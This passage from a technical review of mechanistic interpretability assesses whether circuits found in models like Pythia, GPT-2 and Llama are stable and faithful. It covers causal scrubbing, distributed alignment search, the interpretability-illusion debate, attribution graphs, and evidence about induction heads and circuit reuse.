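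Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference was reliable in every model but never exceeded 0.032. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all five conditions. Someone who looked only at the edges could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

To test this, they started with edges found in all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

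| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12 points | 10 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30 points | 28 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45 points | 43 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51 points | 49 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 76 points | 73 points |

Adding edges from one band gained 81% to 97% as much on other bands as on that band. Adding the same number of random edges gained at most 3 points.

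Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. Yet they also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The experiment probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, it measures how well whole circuits transfer between bands, which is still evidence about whether the bands share a mechanism but doesn't isolate the edges that differ.

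The core alone recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept edges found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. The core also contains heads expected in a copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that, like induction heads, attend from the final position to the answer.

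The knock-out results also suggest a single mechanism. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the rest. If the model had several independent ways to copy, removing one should have left another working. ACDC doesn't guarantee this result because, unlike the search that Chen and colleagues used on IOI, it doesn't favour circuits whose removal disables the rest of the model.

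A smaller study of verb agreement gave similar results. Edges outside the core transferred at 94% to 99%, and those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### Scoring nodes instead of edges

Researchers can see the differences between these circuits only if they test the exact edges. Many studies instead keep all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. A head with one edge in the circuit may have hundreds outside it, and this test leaves those intact too.

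Scoring by node raised the core's accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to 97%. A set of edges that mostly fails at the task therefore looked almost complete. This core was deliberately incomplete, so the inflation would usually be smaller for a finished circuit. Scoring by node can also understate a circuit's performance, as it did when Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit.

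### Could these tests detect a second mechanism?

Finding no difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one, which is why Bayat Makou and colleagues trained their small two-rule transformers. A cue at the start of the prompt signals whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In the six models they used, copying depended on attention heads, while answering from the table depended on MLP layers.

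Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on each other's prompts was 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use different kinds of components, but it would be much harder to distinguish two that share most of their heads.

On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampling ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But under zero ablation, the three largest models' circuits could barely do the task, so their accuracy was too low to show much of an advantage. Under mean ablation, the advantage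 in those models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger than under resampling but not statistically significant. A small real difference between the bands is therefore still possible.

Circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The full model is at least 93% accurate on every band, so the difficulty of rare words can't explain much of the gap. The circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others, which suggests one mechanism with some extra parts for rare words, though the circuits aren't fully interchangeable.

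A swapping experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues adds only limited evidence on this question. They swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the state probably contains the answer, so swapping it would change the output however the model had worked the answer out.

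They also found that pairs of circuits in the larger models agree on 78% to 93% of prompts about whether the answer is right. If two circuits each have accuracy $a$ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies were 88% to 96%, which gives 79% to 92%. The observed agreement is therefore about what one would expect from unrelated errors.

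*Explanation Multiplicity* applied the same kind of measure to 7,561 IOI circuits from GPT-2 small and reached the opposite conclusion, that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The circuits came from different combinations of published settings, and the median pair shared 4% of its edges. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, which was barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

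However, many of these circuits don't do the task. A third have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits choose the right name about 51% of the time. Two circuits that choose at random will agree no more often than chance, whatever the model's mechanism is. The large circuits are a better test because they are up to 95% accurate. Kappa stays below 0.05 at every size, so even accurate circuits tend to fail on different sentences. If they all captured the same mechanism, we would expect them to fail on the same sentences.

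### A stable circuit for animacy

Some circuits are much more stable. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models predict whether the next noun should name a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. They scored each model by the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things.

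They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and kept the smallest circuit in each that was at least 85% faithful. These circuits contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. Three searches with different random seeds, each on its own sample of 500 sentence pairs, found circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. The circuits were also 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random circuits of the same size. Méloux and colleagues also used EAP-IG, so the method doesn't always produce the instability they found.

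Part of the difference comes from how edges are defined. An attention head receives separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and Punzo and colleagues merged these into one edge before comparing circuits. Two circuits can then match even if one changes where a head attends and the other changes what it copies.

The samples also mostly recombined the same words, because all the sentences follow one template and come from ten groups of 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Punzo and colleagues searched only on pairs where the model already gave a clear preference in the right direction, and they kept the metric, the type of corrupted prompt and the discovery method the same. The high overlap shows that the search is stable under resampling, but not that it would be stable if the wording or settings changed.

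They did test one such change by replacing the target nouns with names of people, places and products, removing the final "the", and searching again.

| Model | Overlap of old and new circuits at equal size | Old circuit's accuracy on names | New circuit's accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.46 | 69% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 89% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.68 | 83% | 87% |
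| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 79% | 92% |

The accuracies in the last column are for the smallest new circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. In Llama, that circuit had 1,358 edges, compared with 16,806 in the old one. Their overlap, not matched for size, was only 0.075, even though the old circuit contained 94% of the new one's edges. Llama's old circuit also did better on names than the new one, so the low overlap here clearly doesn't indicate a second mechanism. In GPT-2 small and Qwen, the old circuits did noticeably worse than the new ones, so they probably lack something the model uses for names.

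When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the targets, the original circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models scored 84% to 94%. They conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour, not *the* circuit for animacy.

They also looked for a backup circuit by removing the original and searching the rest of the model, and found none that worked. But one of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer. If a model needs that connection to process words at all, removing it would disable any backup too.

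### What would count against a shared mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a discovery method samples from a class of equivalent subgraphs. On this reading, the mechanism is what the subgraphs share, and most of the differences between them are noise. This would explain how circuits with an overlap of 0.37 can perform each other's functions.

Researchers could use the same reading to excuse almost any result, though. They could dismiss a difference in edges as noise and a failed transfer as a bad sample, or loosen the definition of "shared" until the shared part works. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the edges found in all five conditions mostly fail at the task, while those found in at least three succeed. To avoid choosing the definition to fit the result, researchers could fix it using one set of searches and test the resulting core on new searches. They should also compare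 the core with random selections of the same number of edges from the same circuits. If the random selections do just as well, the fact that an edge is shared is no evidence that it matters.

A property that two circuits share is also evidence of a shared mechanism only if it could have differed between them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found with two different samples of prompts had overlaps of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but their steering vectors were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector is an average over many parts of a circuit, so replacing some of those parts changes it very little. The similarity of the vectors is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share a mechanism.

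Two circuits can give the same answers through different mechanisms. The three-edge IOI subgraph usually gives the right answer, but apparently by a different method from the intact model's. Circuits that share a mechanism should also give the same answers on sentences designed to distinguish such methods, and their internal signals should match those in the intact model.

Finally, a failed transfer has to count as evidence against a single shared mechanism. Rai and colleagues saw transfer fail in both directions on seven pairs of task variants, and a shared mechanism explains those failures poorly unless larger circuits do transfer.

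The two groups of verb-agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found would make a good test, because they share almost no edges. If each group's circuits fail on the other group's sentences, GPT-2 small probably has two mechanisms for verb agreement. If they succeed, the mechanism still can't be a shared set of edges. At most, the circuits share an algorithm that the model implements in two places.

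## Is the account of what each part does correct?

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a model pass information to which others, but not what the information is. Two researchers can therefore agree on every edge of the IOI circuit and still disagree about the algorithm. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", both may accept that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John". But one may think the signal means "avoid the name John", and the other "avoid the second name". Both accounts predict "Mary", and the circuit's faithfulness score is the same either way.

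Researchers can test whether the S-inhibition heads' signal carries the repeated name or its position by running the model on the sentence with the first two names reversed ("John and Mary went to the park, John gave a book to") and copying the signal into the original run. If the signal carries the name, nothing should change, because "John" is the repeated name in both sentences. If it carries the position, it should steer the name movers away from the first name in the original sentence, "Mary", and the model should answer "John". Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads send both signals and that position matters more.

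### Swaps that should change nothing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends this kind of swap to test a whole account at once. In its example, a model reads three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D, but the hypothesis treats C and the third number as irrelevant.

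If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. B's activation should not be, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. C should be able to run on any input at all. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every swap of this kind that the hypothesis allows:

1. It picks a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should mean "yes".
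2. It draws another input for which D should mean "yes", say (1, 9, 2). Here A should mean "no" and B should mean "yes".
3. It draws one input that matches (1, 9, 2) on A's check, say (2, 8, 8), and another that matches it on B's check, say (0, 4, 1).
4. It gives A the 2 and B the 4, and fills in all the irrelevant numbers at random.

The swaps may replace all the original numbers, but the model should still answer "yes". The algorithm repeats this many times and averages the score. A drop means that at least one swap removed information the model was using. The score doesn't show whether, for example, D depends on C, or A's real cutoff is 5, so that its activations on 8 and 4 are not equivalent.

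Redwood Research tested an account of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. According to the account, two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Redwood scored the account on a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. The account scored 88% with added claims about where the first two heads get their information, 84% with claims about the third head instead, and 72% with both sets of claims.

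The standard account of induction heads did much worse, recovering 35% in a two-layer model on web text where induction was likely to help. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by adding more routes for information to the account. For example, in the revised account, the head's attention can depend on comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one.

It is hard to say how good 86% is. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote that he didn't really know how to interpret such numbers. He also said that the results were part of why the group gave up interpretability research, and that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. A reader replied that published accounts of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test.

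A high score can also mislead. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. An account that leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, may score too well. Vague accounts also pass more easily because they permit fewer swaps. Suppose someone claims that A passes on the exact first number, not just a yes or no. A's activation can then be swapped only with one from an input with the same first number, so this account passes whenever the yes-or-no account does.

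### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that shouldn't change the model's output if the account is correct, so it can't show that a part does anything. Suppose that in the data the second number exceeds 3 whenever the first does. A model could then ignore the first number and rely on the second, and an account in which it uses both would still pass.

An interchange intervention tests for this. Run the model on (1, 2, 9), where the answer is "no", and copy in A's activation from (5, 0, 4). On the hypothesis, the first check now succeeds and the answer should become "yes". A model that ignores A would still answer "no". Researchers make the same swap in the algorithm and in the model for $n$ pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and count how often the answers match:

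$$\text{interchange intervention accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{model}(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = \text{algorithm}(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\,\big]$$

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a model if every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the model with the same effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this idea as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. More than one account can still meet this standard, as with Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks. In our example, the predicted answer after every swap is the same whether A passes on a yes or no or the exact number, so both explanations are valid.

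In a language model, researchers usually don't know in advance where to find a value such as A's. It may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to swap by gradient descent, rewarding directions that make the model's answers match the algorithm's. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the swap is

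$$h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

This changes the activation along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone.

### The interpretability illusion

A search that rewards the right effect may create a pathway instead of finding one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue as follows:

1. Swapping along a direction can change the answer only if the two inputs differ along it and later layers respond to it.
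2. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. The inputs may differ along a disconnected direction, which later layers ignore. Later layers may respond to a dormant direction, along which the inputs don't differ.
3. A swap along the diagonal between the two picks up the difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.
4. The answer can therefore change through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

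They illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the hidden state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from a run on 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third neuron's value would have given the same output, but that neuron still holds 1.

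They then looked for the IOI position signal in GPT-2 small, both in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found it unimportant. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside it are disconnected, because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output dimensions. Each swap used a pair of sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

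| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Swapping only the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens that preference. Removing the disconnected part of the residual stream direction reduces its effect only a little. All earlier components write to the residual stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the swap.

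Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a circuit. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism, so this result counts against another reading they acknowledge, in which the MLP really holds two position signals that cancel out.

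### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, this direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping in the activation from input 5 along it while the network runs on input 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction it should accept.

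The general point is sound, but the example depends on the length of the vector. A swap requires a direction of length 1, and this one has a length of about 0.45. When rescaled to length 1, it gives exactly 5 and passes, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. The illusory diagonal passes too, because the network's output depends on only one combination of neurons, and both directions reduce to that combination once the disconnected part is removed. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works.

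Their second objection is that DAS found nothing in the MLP, and so gave no false result, because interchange accuracy was 4.2% for a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They also object to measuring success by the logit difference, because it can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

Their own results show why accuracy can also miss something. When they searched each head in layer 8 separately, accuracy was 0% for every head, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. But when they searched the whole layer, leaving out one head at a time, those two heads mattered most. If several parts send the same signal, changing one may weaken the model's preference without flipping its answer. The better evidence against the MLP is that swapping all of it doesn't weaken the preference at all.

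Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that could make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this tests only the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", and that such a direction would probably not work on new facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI direction, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

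### Any algorithm fits if the map is free enough

DAS can only rotate the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and a model might store a value in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any network that does a task can be matched to any algorithm for the task, so the test can't distinguish between algorithms.

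The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always give different hidden states, and that some hidden state at each layer leads to each output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps. If the hidden state identifies the exact prompt, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that recognises both prompts and changes the state to one that produces the required answer.

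They showed that this can happen in practice by using flexible non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm, a version of the position account of IOI, works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. With these maps, the algorithm matched even randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy, although an untrained model has learned nothing about names. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave an almost perfect match at every step. The match under linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

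Testing on new data gives some protection. The flexible maps' accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. For models that can do a task, Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only if there is reason to think that the model stores the relevant features linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

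Even a linear map can give a false account of what a model uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but connects to nothing. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that an intervention that changes the subject from male to female also changes "is" to "are". The result wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose a verb's number.

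This resembles the dormant pathway, except that the model uses the second direction in normal runs and the two directions represent different concepts. In the imagined case, a normal run would reveal the mistake because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". Real cases may be harder to notice. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such spurious links when it used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

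### Replacing heads with learned features

If a part has several jobs, even a perfect test can't find a single job that describes it. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature has a value of 1, the other two read as −0.5, and a cutoff at zero removes this interference as long as the features rarely occur together. But each neuron then responds to more than one feature, so a label that fits it on one task may be wrong on another. Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one possible reason their circuits of heads and MLP layers were not task-specific.

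Some researchers therefore build circuits from learned features. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

This can make the parts easier to understand, but it can also mean describing less of the model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the feature circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in an early project of this kind had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Plausible labels for every node explain little of a model's behaviour if the circuit leaves most of that behaviour out.

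### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* took this approach further. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph that shows how the active features in this "replacement model" affect one another and the answer.

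Two adjustments make this possible. The first is to add an error node for each token and layer, which supplies the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. If the real MLP writes 10 in some direction and the transcoder writes 7, the error node adds 3. The replacement model then matches the original on that prompt, but nobody has explained what the error nodes do, so a graph could match the model perfectly even if most of the influence ran through them.

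The second adjustment is to fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at the values they had on the prompt. The effect of one feature on another then becomes a simple product, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from it to the target. A feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. However, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. On an IOI sentence, it could show a name mover copying "Mary" but not why the head attended to "Mary", which is most of what the IOI circuit is meant to explain.

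*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Because a graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to check it by perturbing features in the original model. Suppose the graph for "The currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands is the" shows a path through a feature labelled "France" to the answer "euro". If researchers suppress that feature and activate one for Japan, the original model should answer "yen". If it still answers "euro", the graph probably omits another path.

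*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a more systematic check on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. It ablated one feature at a time in the original model and compared the effect on a target feature with the graph's prediction. The graphs were about as accurate as those from an earlier, similar test on a language model. But the 86 target features came from the project's own case studies, so they may not be typical.

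A successful perturbation mainly confirms what a feature does to later parts of the model. The label also describes what activates the feature, and that description could be wrong, because a transcoder could learn to connect an input to an output that usually occurs with it, even if the original MLP computes that output from something else. This is less likely when a transcoder is trained on ordinary text than when a search selects only for the right effect, but it is still possible.

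People still make many of the decisions in circuit tracing. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, for example, human experts derived the final circuit from each attribution graph. Anthropic also says, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that attribution graphs only partially reveal the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

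## Evidence that circuits recur and support predictions

Researchers who defend circuits argue that an artefact of certain prompts or a certain kind of ablation shouldn't turn up in other models, form at a predictable point in training, or help anyone predict what a model will do on new inputs. This argument doesn't rest on any single faithfulness score. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) cites the recurrence of induction heads and similar circuits as a sign that they perform stable functions. Induction also did best among the circuits from trained models that Shi and colleagues tested.

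### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most of this improvement, which they called in-context learning and measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens.

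In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The two changes could have a common cause. For example, models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In the modified models, each head can blend the key at position $j$ with the one before it, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

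$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If induction heads drive in-context learning, then in-context learning should now appear even in one-layer models. It did, and it also appeared earlier in training in deeper models.

The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence that induction heads supply *most* in-context learning accordingly:

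| Argument | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
| Some of the heads also do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
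| The known mechanism should have this effect | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

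In all 12 models Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ablating function vector heads hurt this kind of learning more than ablating induction heads. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they also ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as ablating random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, so small models were a poor guide to large ones here.

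Induction heads mattered more for Olsson and colleagues' measure in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three models with different designs. The original finding is therefore fairly well supported for the loss on later tokens, but it doesn't extend to learning a task from examples.

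Many function vector heads start out as induction heads, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training billion-parameter models with little incentive to copy. They excluded from the training loss every token that an induction head could predict, 31.7% of the data. The resulting model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random tokens. In a shorter run, excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

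On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, the model with suppressed copying scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Without the prompts that happened to contain the right answer in an example, the scores were 22.1% and 15.1%, respectively. Function vector heads still formed in the model with suppressed copying. It had fewer and weaker induction heads, so it may still have needed a few, but it didn't need the usual abrupt change.

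Olsson and colleagues also reported an induction head that helps with translation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate kind of head that copies whole words by meaning and is responsible for word-level translation. When they ablated the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

### The IOI circuit across training and scale

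*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, verb agreement and gendered pronouns through 300 billion tokens of training. It used EAP-IG on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Name movers, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned IOI or just before.

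Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected kinds of head:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads' input to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could affect the step}}$$

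The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This finding supports the view that an algorithm can persist while its components change, but it also means that a circuit diagram listing the heads at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next. Researchers using this measure can choose new heads at every checkpoint, with tests based on what such heads do in other models. The measure would show if those heads stopped mattering, but not what accounts for the rest of the effect, which can be nearly half.

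The algorithm also varied somewhat between models. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads, but the larger models' circuits do. The kind of head that opposes the right answer in GPT-2 small helps the Pythia models, because there it lowers the score of the wrong name. Applying the GPT-2 small account directly to Pythia would therefore give the wrong sign for these heads' effect. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more nodes.

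### Repairing one task with another task's circuit

Circuits would be more useful if models reused them, since researchers wouldn't have to start again for every task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) first reproduces the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then compares it with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task whose prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil.

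The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 heads. Four others appear only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit, so the overlap is 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. The main difference is that in Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads and pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about.

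GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, though it always chose one of the three colours. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. They forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

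The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so this isn't a practical repair. Part of the gain was also almost guaranteed, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. This is better evidence, because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would be a useful control.

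The high overlap doesn't extend to every pair of tasks or every model. The Greater-Than circuit shared 17% of its components with IOI and 22% with Colored Objects. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also in the top ten for Colored Objects, but in GPT-2 XL none were. Several XL heads still acted as movers on both tasks, so reuse may be easier to see by comparing heads' functions than by comparing their importance rankings.

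Shared output formats can also be mistaken for shared reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selects heads using symbolic prompts, tests them on the same problems in ordinary language, and finds some reuse. But both versions require a yes or no, so the heads may be shared only because they help produce that kind of answer. Similarly, the IOI and Colored Objects tasks both end with copying a word from the prompt.

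### Why might circuits recur?

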